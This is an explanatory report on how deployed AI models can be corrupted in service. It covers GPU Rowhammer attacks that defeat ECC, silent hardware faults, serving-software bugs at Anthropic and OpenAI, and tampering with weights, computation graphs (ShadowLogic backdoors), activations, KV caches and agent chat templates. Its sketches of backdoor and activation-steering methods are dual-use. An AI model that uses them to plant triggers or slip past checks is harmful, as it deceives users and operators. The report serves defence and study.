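In April 2026, three research groups announced attacks that went beyond damaging a neighbour's data by using bit flips to take control of the host, the computer that contains the GPU.

The attacks target page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program can use. A GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them. A flip in the right entry can give a program access to the tables, and the program can then grant itself access to the rest of the GPU's memory. An attacker can then write any value to any weight, including weights stored in cells that Rowhammer cannot flip.

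An attack is harder to extend from the GPU to the host if the computer has an active IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Hu and colleagues gained access to all of the host's memory from an A6000 with the IOMMU off, and GeForge, by Junpeng Wan and colleagues, also needed it off. Many Linux computers leave it off by default. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes GeForge's demonstration on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, which ended with unrestricted control of the host.

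*GPUBreach* succeeded with the IOMMU on. Lin and colleagues gained full control of the computer by corrupting data that the GPU is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver on the host trusts. All three attacks worked only with ECC off.

*GPUBreach* also attacked models without changing their weights, so comparing the weights with the original file would not reveal the attack. The researchers altered one branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs much of a model's arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory. This reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero.

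Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence of how widespread the flaw is. They tested 17 A6000 cards and found flips on 16 of them, so the flaw was not unique to the single card tested in *GPUHammer*. The number of flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. They also tested eight cards from the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada, and found no flips. All 25 cards had memory from Samsung, so the study provides little evidence about cards with memory from other manufacturers.

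The direction of a flip also matters, because flips in a weight's top exponent bit do the most harm when they go from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues recorded 379 flips in a test on one A6000, and 347 of them went from 0 to 1. Other tests have produced many flips in the opposite direction, so this pattern may not hold for every card or kind of data.

### GPUThor and the failure of ECC

Until August 2026, turning on ECC stopped every published Rowhammer attack on a GPU. *GPUThor* got past ECC by producing so many bit flips that two or three sometimes landed in the same ECC-protected group of bits.

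The table gives the rates that *GPUThor* lists for each attack, all with ECC off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

At the highest rate, about one bit in 23,000 can flip, compared with one in 540 million in *GPUHammer*. The highest rate approaches the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that an attack called Blacksmith achieved on ordinary DDR4 memory.

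Lin and colleagues describe this as up to 23,500 times as many flips as *GPUHammer* and 500 times as many as *GDDRHammer*, but those figures compare different cards. On the A6000 alone, the rate was about 7,200 times *GPUHammer*'s and 151 times *GDDRHammer*'s. When Lin and colleagues ran *GPUHammer* and their own attack on the same A5000, theirs produced 143 times as many flips. Hu and colleagues measured rates well above 758 in other tests, using a different procedure. By any of these comparisons, the increase is large enough to matter for ECC.

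With ECC off, the researchers found 387 places where two bits had flipped within 16 bytes and two places, both on the A5000, where three had. ECC should detect the double flips but could misidentify each triple flip as a single one.

The researchers could test this directly only on the A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards did not let them turn ECC on. The evidence for those three is that they produced double flips, and in one case triple flips, that such a code could not correct. With ECC on, the researchers demonstrated control of the host only from the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack achieved it from all four cards.

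The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that a one-day test of one memory bank with ECC on produced 11 detected errors and one silent error. The paper's later version covers four banks and reports 94 detected errors, but still only one silent error. In that silent error, ECC treated three flips as one and changed a fourth bit, as in the example above.

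When these cards detect an error they can't correct, they stop every program and need a reset. This interrupts the service, but the provider then has to reload the model, which should remove any damage to the weights in GPU memory. With one silent error for every 94 detected, an attacker who hammered at random would probably crash the card many times before corrupting anything unnoticed. The A6000 also marked itself as defective within 18 hours, after the ninth detected error in one bank.

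However, the researchers found a way to locate useful combinations of flips without causing those crashes. Preparation took about four days on the A6000, and the attack took less than two minutes. Using the silent error, they gained full control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

Detected errors were also exploitable because the GPU does not stop immediately, so programs can briefly use the corrupted data. When the IOMMU was off, this gave an attacker enough time to take control of the host and keep it after the GPU crashed. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

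These demonstrations targeted page tables, so *GPUThor* doesn't show an attacker silently changing chosen weights through ECC. That would require a triple flip in the right eight weights, and the fourth bit that ECC changes would have to be harmless or useful to the attacker. Taking control of the machine first is easier and lets the attacker change any weights.

### NVIDIA's guidance

NVIDIA published its first notice about the problem in July 2025, after *GPUHammer*. According to The Hacker News (2025), the company told customers that the risk varies with the memory device, platform, design and system settings. It mainly recommended turning on ECC, which was sound advice against the attacks known at the time.

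A second notice followed in August 2026. OSG (2026), which provides shared computing for research, summarizes it in an advisory to its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC with the IOMMU, and choosing data-centre products where customers need more assurance. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how customers share GPUs. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone does not fully fix a hardware problem.

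The IOMMU protects the host's memory from the GPU, but it does not protect the weights in GPU memory from another program on the same card. It therefore helps a provider worried about model integrity less than one worried about losing control of the host. According to the advisory, NVIDIA believes a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is consistent with the attack that used detected errors, but *GPUThor* used a silent error to reach the host with the IOMMU on.

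Monitoring ECC's count of corrected errors looks more promising. An attacker trying to produce a triple flip will usually cause many single flips along the way, so a sudden rise in the count is a useful warning, even though the triple flip itself appears as an ordinary correction. Lin and colleagues caution that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing, so operators need to check it often.

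Keeping customers who don't trust each other on separate cards removes the simplest form of the attack, but it costs more and doesn't help if the provider's own server runs a malicious program. Confidential computing would prevent such tampering only if the hardware also checked memory for changes, because encryption alone does not stop bits from flipping.

A lasting solution probably needs new hardware. *GPUThor* suggests stronger error-correcting codes that can fix several flips, or memory that counts how often each row is activated. A software update cannot add either one to cards already in use.

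### Data-centre GPUs and real attacks

Nobody has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer flips on a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most large AI systems use. *GPUHammer* found none on an A100, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA also saw none on cards with HBM2e, the type of memory in the A100 that *GPUHammer* tested.

These results are reassuring but limited. The *GPUHammer* test used a much weaker attack than those available a year later, and *GPUThor* tested only one gigabyte of the A30's memory. *GPUThor*'s attack was also designed around the refresh defence in GDDR6, so it may have failed on the A30 only because the defence works differently there. *GPUThor* cites a 2023 study of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips by Ataberk Olgun and colleagues, so researchers do not regard this kind of memory as immune.

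Reports that *GPUThor* could work on an A100 need the same care. The paper argues that server cards from the A100 onwards still rely on the same strength of ECC, so a triple flip could be mistaken for a correctable error and allow an attacker to take control. But this applies only if someone can produce a triple flip on such a card, and nobody has yet shown even a single flip on one. The H100 and its successors also correct errors inside the memory chips. *GPUHammer* said in 2025 that this would probably hide single flips, but warned that future attacks causing several flips at once might get past it.

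Some newer graphics cards have also resisted the attacks. *GPUThor* produced no flips on the L4, L40 or A10, which companies often use for inference, or on several consumer and workstation models.

In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls this kind of attack complex and largely theoretical. That view is reasonable for the largest AI services. Their users send text and cannot run their own programs on the GPU, and many of these services use hardware on which nobody has demonstrated a bit flip. To change a model's behaviour in a particular way, an attacker would also need to know its weights or those of a closely related model.

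The case is weaker for a small provider that serves an open-weight model from a rented workstation card. An attacker may be able to rent time on the same card and download the same weights, and the cloud company may have left ECC off. A malicious software package could also give an attacker the necessary access, even on a card that nobody else shares. The skill required is also falling, because several of the research groups have published their code and *GPUThor* planned a code release for 15 November 2026.

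The researchers ran all these attacks on their own or rented computers. Neither *GPUThor* nor OSG's advisory reports one against a real victim. Victims might not recognize such an attack, though, because with ECC off, a flipped weight leaves no entry in an error log. A provider that noticed strange answers would probably restart the server and lose the evidence.

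## Accidental corruption and faults in live services

Hardware also corrupts data without any attacker, and companies with large data centres have measured how often. In 2021, Meta and Google each reported that some of their processors computed wrong results without raising an error. Google's engineers called the faulty units "mercurial cores" (a core is one of several computing units in a processor). These cores failed on certain rarely used instructions, which made a large data-analysis program give wrong answers. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* describes one of Meta's cases, in which a database lost rows because a simple calculation wrongly returned 0.

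In cases like these, memory can hold the right numbers while the processor gets the arithmetic wrong. ECC doesn't help because it checks stored data, not calculations. Reloading clean weights doesn't help either, because the processor will keep making the same kind of mistake.

### How many chips are faulty

Earlier research mostly blamed silent errors on cosmic rays and assumed about one fault per million devices. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one per thousand and attributes many of the errors to defects in the silicon. According to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, manufacturers of commercial chips aim for about 100 defective parts per million, so Meta's rate is about ten times the target. Alibaba found a lower rate of 361 per million, or about one in 2,800, according to Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*.

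Neither number is strong evidence about GPUs. Alibaba's comes from ordinary processors. Meta links its rate to the growing density of AI chips, but it had already published the same figure in its early work on ordinary processors, so the 2025 post may not contain a new count. Both companies could also count only the faults they found, and SIGARCH calls "measuring the SDC rate" (SDC is silent data corruption) a contradiction in terms.

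Meta reported six silent corruptions in 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, according to Lockwood's *Silent data corruption*. That is one per 144,000 GPU-days, or one in nearly 400 years on a single GPU. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 GPUs would have one about every day and a half. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of silent corruption in language-model training, reports that Google's Gemini team estimated it could affect their training every one to two weeks. Lockwood adds that Google did not explain exactly how it detected these events, or whether its method caught small errors as well as large ones.

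These rates may not apply to inference, because servers don't track the loss, the running measure of prediction error that engineers use to detect faults during training.

### Screening for faulty chips

Meta looks for faulty chips in three ways. Fleetscanner tests machines that are already out of service for repairs or firmware upgrades, and takes 45 to 60 days to cover every machine. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside live work, and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores on which ordinary programs fail in suspicious ways, without running any tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

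Testing on live machines is faster but can interfere with the work they are doing. Meta (2022) warned that the tests can leave behind settings that affect performance, and recommended both live and offline testing. If a fault escapes the quick live tests, the chip could give wrong results for up to two months before its next full check.

A chip can also pass every test and still be faulty, because many defects appear only with particular inputs. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs. At a billion pairs per second, testing them all would take about 585 years, and the result could still change with the chip's temperature, voltage or age.

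### What ByteDance found in its GPUs

The most detailed evidence on GPUs comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs that silently corrupted calculations in the company's training clusters. Ten failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 caused problems during training.

Testing before deployment caught 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. A GPU that worked correctly when a provider loaded a model may therefore become faulty while serving it.

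Error reports, performance counters, ECC counts, temperatures and clock speeds all looked the same on the faulty GPUs as on healthy ones. Zheng and colleagues deliberately studied silent faults, so this doesn't show that most hardware faults are silent. They cite Meta's figure that silent corruption in GPUs caused about 1.4% of the hardware failures in one of its large training runs. That figure leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed.

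Some GPUs made errors every time the researchers repeated the work that had exposed the fault, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. If a fault appears with probability p in each run, the chance that n test runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

With p at one in 10,000, even 10,000 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it.

Standard tests performed poorly for this reason. The table shows the share of ByteDance's confirmed faulty GPUs that each method detected.

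| Method | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | 17.5% |
| GPU-Burn, a general stress test | 20% |
| Watching the loss and related training measures | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults | 37.5% |
| SDCHunter, ByteDance's own system | 100% |

SDCHunter repeats the same training work on two groups of GPUs and compares hashes of their intermediate results. Its perfect score is partly circular, because ByteDance had relied heavily on SDCHunter to find the faulty GPUs. When the researchers introduced artificial faults, it caught 91% of them. The low scores of the other methods are more informative, and Hardware Sentinel's result suggests that Meta's success with it may not extend to GPUs.

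Zheng and colleagues don't give the size of the fleet, so their study doesn't show what share of GPUs are faulty. They didn't study inference, but several of the faulty GPUs first failed in operations that inference also uses, such as attention and the routines that run a mixture-of-experts model.

Errors also depended on the number format. Four GPUs with faults in matrix multiplication all computed correctly in two 16-bit formats, but three failed in a 32-bit format and two failed with 8-bit integers. The same GPU might therefore run a 16-bit model correctly but make errors with a copy quantized to 8-bit integers. Four GPUs are too few to show how common this is.

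Many of the errors would be hard to recognize from the numbers alone. One GPU's results were off by less than 0.001 on average. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large simulation of faults in a data-centre GPU, in which only about 1% of silent errors produced infinity or "not a number" and most bit-flip events changed more than one bit. A filter for invalid numbers would therefore miss nearly all silent errors, and experiments that flip single bits don't represent them well.

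### Hardware faults during inference

None of these companies has published a rate of silent corruption for language-model inference. Meta says that a lasting fault in an inference system can affect thousands of users and alter the output of language models. Large errors are fairly easy to detect, but small ones can take hundreds of engineers to trace, and Meta can't safely use the affected cluster until they find the faulty machine. One of Meta's methods records the normal range of each neuron's output and checks live calculations against it. Meta suggests checking only a sample because the method takes a lot of computation.

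The memory in Meta's own inference chip, MTIA 2i, has no built-in ECC, and Meta's engineers considered running it without any, since recommendation models can tolerate some error. They then found memory errors on 24% of a sample of 1,700 servers, usually on only one card per server. Each server holds 24 of the chips, so if one chip was at fault in each affected server, about one chip in 100 had errors.

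Deliberate bit flips showed that errors in certain places could corrupt the output. The engineers tried checking the memory with hashes, but this slowed the chip too much. They eventually turned on a form of ECC that runs in the memory controller, although it cut throughput by 10% to 15%. Other kinds of memory may have very different error rates, but the result is a reason to be cautious about renting GPUs with ECC off.

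*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's investigation of crashes in the database that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected documents. Engineers examined a few crashes and at first ruled out a hardware fault, because the crashes came from several regions and types of machine. They then analysed a year of crash records and found two unrelated causes, an 18-year-old software bug and a processor fault that made a single physical machine compute incorrectly.

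Several weeks of stress testing on that machine failed to reproduce the error, but the crashes stopped once OpenAI took the machine out of service. OpenAI had used it through a series of virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the fault seemed to move from one virtual machine to another. Any company that rents its servers could have the same difficulty. Bronson's team relied on counting crashes, a method that would not have found the machine if it had only returned slightly wrong search results.

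### Anthropic's three bugs

Software faults can change a model's answers even when the weights and the chips are sound. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the best-documented case, in which three overlapping bugs made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own software.

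| Bug | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September, with the last fixes on 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong tokens given high probability | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Compiler error in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5, about 26 August to 4 or 5 September; Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

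The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers made the problem much worse. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. On Amazon's service, misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

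A small error rate can affect many users because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of at least one bad response. In practice the errors clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. As a result, some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

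Standard tests can easily miss a fault of this size. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right. Chance alone typically moves that score by about 1.3 percentage points. A bug that ruined 0.8% of the answers would lower it by only about 0.6 points, and Anthropic's bug did less damage than that to each answer it affected. The company also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live system, where the routing error occurred. Checking the weights might not have helped either, since every server could have held exactly the model its operators intended.

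A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the second bug. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and programs contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic did not test for unexpected characters when it released new server software, but added a test afterwards. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) mentions a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, which fits the dates of this bug.

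The third bug affected how the server chose each token. Claude's software normally considers only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 0.99. To save time, the TPU servers used an approximate method to find these tokens. With some settings and some numbers of simultaneous requests, this method returned the wrong tokens and could leave out the most likely one.

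For example, suppose the leading tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.095. If the server loses the first token, it will choose the second about 76% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.395), even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

Anthropic had seen a related symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround that also hid the deeper fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug was hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on what the chip computed before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were running. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, or automatic checks of small pieces of software. Such a test might have caught this bug, but only with the right combination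 of settings.

Several problems delayed the diagnosis of all three bugs. Anthropic found that its benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not seem to have a common cause. The routing error lasted 30 days, which is direct evidence that a live model can differ from the tested one for weeks.

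### Similar accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team found several small problems but no single large one. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model can choose made it switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also gave slightly worse results in tests, so OpenAI removed it. The report does not explain why that hardware performed worse, so it isn't clear whether the chips were faulty or the software ran differently on them.

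The team had seen no sign of a problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product statistics. It improved the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and moved OpenAI's staff to the same setup as outside customers. The investigation missed another fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch traced it to a version of the Codex program released on 1 October 2025, and reported it more than three months after that release.

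In 2026, Anthropic had another series of complaints, this time without any fault in its inference system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the surrounding product:

- On 4 March, the company reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, to make it faster. This was a deliberate change that it announced to users, and it reversed the decision on 7 April.
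- On 26 March, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction told the model to keep its answers short, which made its programming worse. Anthropic removed it four days later.

The second change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated internal experiment made the problem harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The third change had been tested for several weeks, but only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop in performance. In each case the weights were unchanged and the inference system worked normally, so comparing them with those of the tested model would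 have found no problem.

### Complaints as a detection method

User complaints prompted all three of these investigations. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the first incident, credits detailed user reports with helping the company find the bugs. Complaints are most useful for detecting faults that affect many people and produce visibly wrong output, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Users would find it harder to recognize a fault that slightly lowered the quality of medical or legal advice.

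Deliberate tampering could be even harder to detect. An intruder who changed only a few chosen answers would give most users no reason to complain, and could restore the original weights before anyone investigated. Engineers who noticed something odd would probably suspect an ordinary bug first. Engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks looking for software errors before considering faulty hardware.

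Companies also decide which incidents to publish, and may have legal or commercial reasons to keep a break-in private. Anthropic and OpenAI published these accounts after customers had complained in public. The absence of attacks from these accounts is therefore very weak evidence about how often attackers alter models in service.

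## Security reports on serving software and host machines

An intruder who controls the serving stack can tamper with a model without exploiting a flaw in the memory chips. Software with permission to write to the model's memory can set any weight to any value, load a different model, alter activations during a request or replace the instructions that do the arithmetic. Rowhammer is more limited because it can flip only certain memory cells, so the attacker depends on where the weights are stored.

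This makes subtler changes possible. The attack in *TFL* changed chosen answers with fewer than 50 flips, each of which had to hit the right bit. An intruder with write access can instead change millions of weights by tiny amounts. One way to do so is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 as a method for studying and correcting the facts a language model has learned. It replaces one weight matrix W with

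W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers. For an input x, the layer's output changes by u(v·x). If v matches the inputs that represent one subject, v·x is large for that subject and close to zero for most others. The model then gives a new answer about that subject and mostly keeps its other answers. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a single edit can alter all 16.8 million.

In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used this method on a running model. They asked a small language model the same question twice, the second time with a malicious software library installed, and got answers with fundamentally different meanings. The library edited the weights directly in GPU memory, so the file on disk did not change. Security tools that watch for opened files, new programs and network traffic would miss the edit because it involved none of these.

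The demonstration used a toy model that could answer only a handful of questions, so it is weak evidence of how cleanly the edit would work on a commercial model. The two researchers also work for Stealthium, which sells software to detect such tampering.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

The most widely reported demonstration came from Eclypsium, a company that secures hardware and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device). CNN covered it on 29 October 2026 in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). According to Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), NVIDIA took part in the work.

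In one test, researchers remotely changed a model's weights in memory so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. That time presumably covers only the tampering, since breaking into a well-run data centre would normally take much longer.

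A patient might not recognize the medical advice as dangerous, though a doctor would. Even an expert could mistake an altered estimate of the probability of an invasion for the estimate the model would have given without tampering, because nobody knows the true probability.

*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) says that the operator must have left certain protections off and the attacker needs access to one of two components. The first is the data processing unit (DPU), a card with its own processor that handles networking and security tasks for the server. The second is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. From the DPU, an attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory.

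Load-time checks cannot catch such changes, a weakness that Eclypsium calls an "integrity gap". According to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), the company uses the term for changes to adapters and system prompts (the provider's standing instructions to a model) as well as to weights.

Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, adds that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. Geller also quotes a hypothetical example from Eclypsium's report, in which a small change makes a model more likely to write insecure code. The damage could spread, because the faulty code would remain in other companies' products after the provider repaired the model.

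NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such attacks and that strong memory-access protections block them. This is consistent with Eclypsium's result, because the attack required some protections to be off. The practical risk depends on how often operators leave them off. Schneier on Security notes that BIOS settings leave one such protection, the IOMMU, off by default, which also helped researchers take over host machines through GPU memory. Large AI companies may well change that default, but Eclypsium's demonstration did not measure how many do.

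CNN asked two independent hardware-security experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Their review supports the findings, but less strongly than a second team repeating the attack would. Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It argues that the problem is not specific to NVIDIA and that states such as China, Russia or the United States could use these methods to target specific users.

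Eclypsium sells protection for AI infrastructure, so it benefits when customers worry about this risk. NVIDIA also has commercial interests and had just announced its own security platform. Neither interest makes the result wrong. The demonstration shows what an intruder can do after gaining deep access, but it provides little evidence about how often intruders gain that access. Neither Kalaycı nor 何 gives the invasion probabilities before and after the change, or reports how the altered model answered unrelated questions. Those details would help show whether a provider's regular tests could detect the tampering.

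### Changing the answers without changing the weights

A model's behaviour also depends on its computation graph, the list of operations it performs and the order in which data passes through them. Some file formats store this graph alongside the weights. In October 2024, the security company HiddenLayer described ShadowLogic, a way to plant a backdoor by adding operations to the graph. Let f(x) be the original model's output, and let t(x) be 1 if the input contains the attacker's trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The altered model produces

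y = (1 − t(x)) × f(x) + t(x) × a

where a is the output the attacker wants. Without the trigger, the result is exactly f(x), so an ordinary test would give the same score as before.

HiddenLayer demonstrated such backdoors in an image classifier, an object detector and Phi-3, a small language model. It reported that they survive fine-tuning (further training on new examples), because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the added operations. Comparing the weights with the originals would not reveal that an attacker had altered the graph, but a hash or signature covering the whole file would, if the developer made it before the alteration.

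ShadowLogic requires the attacker to alter the file before the server loads it. It also applies less directly to many language-model servers, including vLLM, which normally read the weights from a file and build the graph from their own program code. On those servers, an intruder would have to change the code, as Lin and colleagues did with NVIDIA's arithmetic library in *GPUBreach*.

An intruder can also change the activations. In 2023, Haoran Wang and Kai Shu described the Trojan Activation Attack, which adds a fixed list of numbers s to a layer's activations h during inference:

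h′ = h + αs

The number α sets how strongly s shifts the model's activations. Researchers can find a suitable s by comparing a model's activations when it behaves in two different ways, such as answering truthfully and untruthfully. Wang and Shu reported that shifting activations this way undermined models' safety training in tests of truthfulness, toxicity, bias and harmful requests. They assumed an attacker who could already modify the computation, so their study shows what an attacker can do with that access but not how to get it. A provider could use the same technique on its own model without telling users.

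Attackers can also tamper with the KV cache. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) disturbed the cached keys of GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B by adding noise, setting them to zero or rotating them. This changed next-token probabilities and reduced performance on later tasks. Such random disturbance mostly makes a model worse and gives the attacker little control over its output.

*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) tested a more directed change, replacing part of the cache in Qwen 3 models with a cache from a conversation on another topic, in 324 combinations of timing, size and depth. The models switched topics only when the cache was replaced in every layer, and they sometimes returned to the original topic later. This suggests that a model can often keep working with a partly damaged cache, although a sudden change of topic is a crude goal for an attack and users would easily notice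 it.

*CacheTrap* (2025) describes a search for a single bit in a model's cached values that, when flipped, makes the model give the classification the attacker chose. The flip leaves no trace in the prompt or the weights, and the evidence disappears when the server discards the cache. However, the attacker has to flip the right bit at the right moment during someone else's request, which is harder than changing a weight.

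### Flaws in model servers

Security researchers regularly find flaws that could give an outsider some of this access. A public flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The table lists examples in software that runs models or the agents built on them.

| Software | Flaw | Possible result | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Triton | CVE-2025-23319 and two related flaws | Control of the server | 8.1 for the highest | Version 25.07 |
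| vLLM with Mooncake | CVE-2025-32444 | Control of the server | 10.0 | Version 0.8.5 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-62164 | A crash, possibly control of the server | 8.8 | Version 0.11.1 |
| Ollama | CVE-2024-28224 | Use or deletion of models | 6.6 | Version 0.1.29 |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Theft of data from memory | 9.1 | Version 0.17.1 |
| NemoClaw with Ollama | CVE-2026-65105 | Lasting hidden instructions | 8.1 | August 2026 |

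The security company Wiz disclosed the three Triton flaws in August 2025. An attacker with no account could combine them to take control of the server, and Wiz warned that the attacker could then steal models or manipulate their answers. The flaws' severity scores understate this risk because each score covers only one flaw.

The more serious vLLM flaw affected only servers that used Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines. The software accepted data over an unprotected connection and unpacked it in a way that could run an attacker's code. vLLM warns operators to isolate the network between their machines because of risks like this.

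In November 2025, the security company Oligo traced unsafe communication code from Meta's Llama Stack to other AI frameworks, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Oligo found that developers had copied code between projects, in some cases almost line for line. A provider that switches frameworks after a security report may therefore still have the same weakness.

A severity score is a poor guide to model integrity. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, that scored 9.1 and could leak prompts, passwords for other services and users' conversations. The flaw let an attacker read memory but not write to it, so by itself it could not change a model. The NemoClaw flaw scored lower but let an attacker change a model's behaviour.

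Ollama released the fix for the memory leak on 25 February 2026, about ten weeks before Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, disclosed it. Cyera estimated that roughly 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, but some of them had presumably installed the fix by then.

NemoClaw is an NVIDIA tool for setting up OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for a user. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) found that one visit to a malicious web page could give an attacker control of the Ollama server behind the agent. The attacker could then plant hidden instructions in the model's chat template, the text and rules that turn a conversation into the format the model expects. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), these instructions would persist across conversations without the user or the agent detecting them.

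The demonstrated attack changed the template, not the weights, although accounts of it call it "model poisoning". The difference may not matter much to the user, because an OpenClaw agent often has access to files and other services, and a hidden instruction could make it leak data or run harmful code. Installing NVIDIA's fix blocks the attack but does not remove instructions already planted, so the user also has to restore a clean template.

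The reports differ on which systems received the fix. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) lists affected Linux versions, while ClawBeat reported in August that fixes existed for macOS and Linux but not for Windows.

The NemoClaw flaw reintroduced a problem that Ollama had fixed in 2024. The catalogue entry for *CVE-2024-28224* (2024) describes the earlier Ollama flaw, which exposed its controls to unauthorized users by the same general method, with no recorded exploitation. NemoClaw's configuration made the server reachable from outside and disabled a check that would have blocked such access. A specialist named Barr told SiliconANGLE that the risk was not really in the model but "in the plumbing around it".

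NVIDIA's bulletin of 25 August 2026 covered 18 flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell, the restricted environment in which NemoClaw runs agents. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9, and that one let a program escape the restrictions. Such a flaw matters for integrity when the model and agent share a computer, because a compromised agent could then reach the software serving its model.

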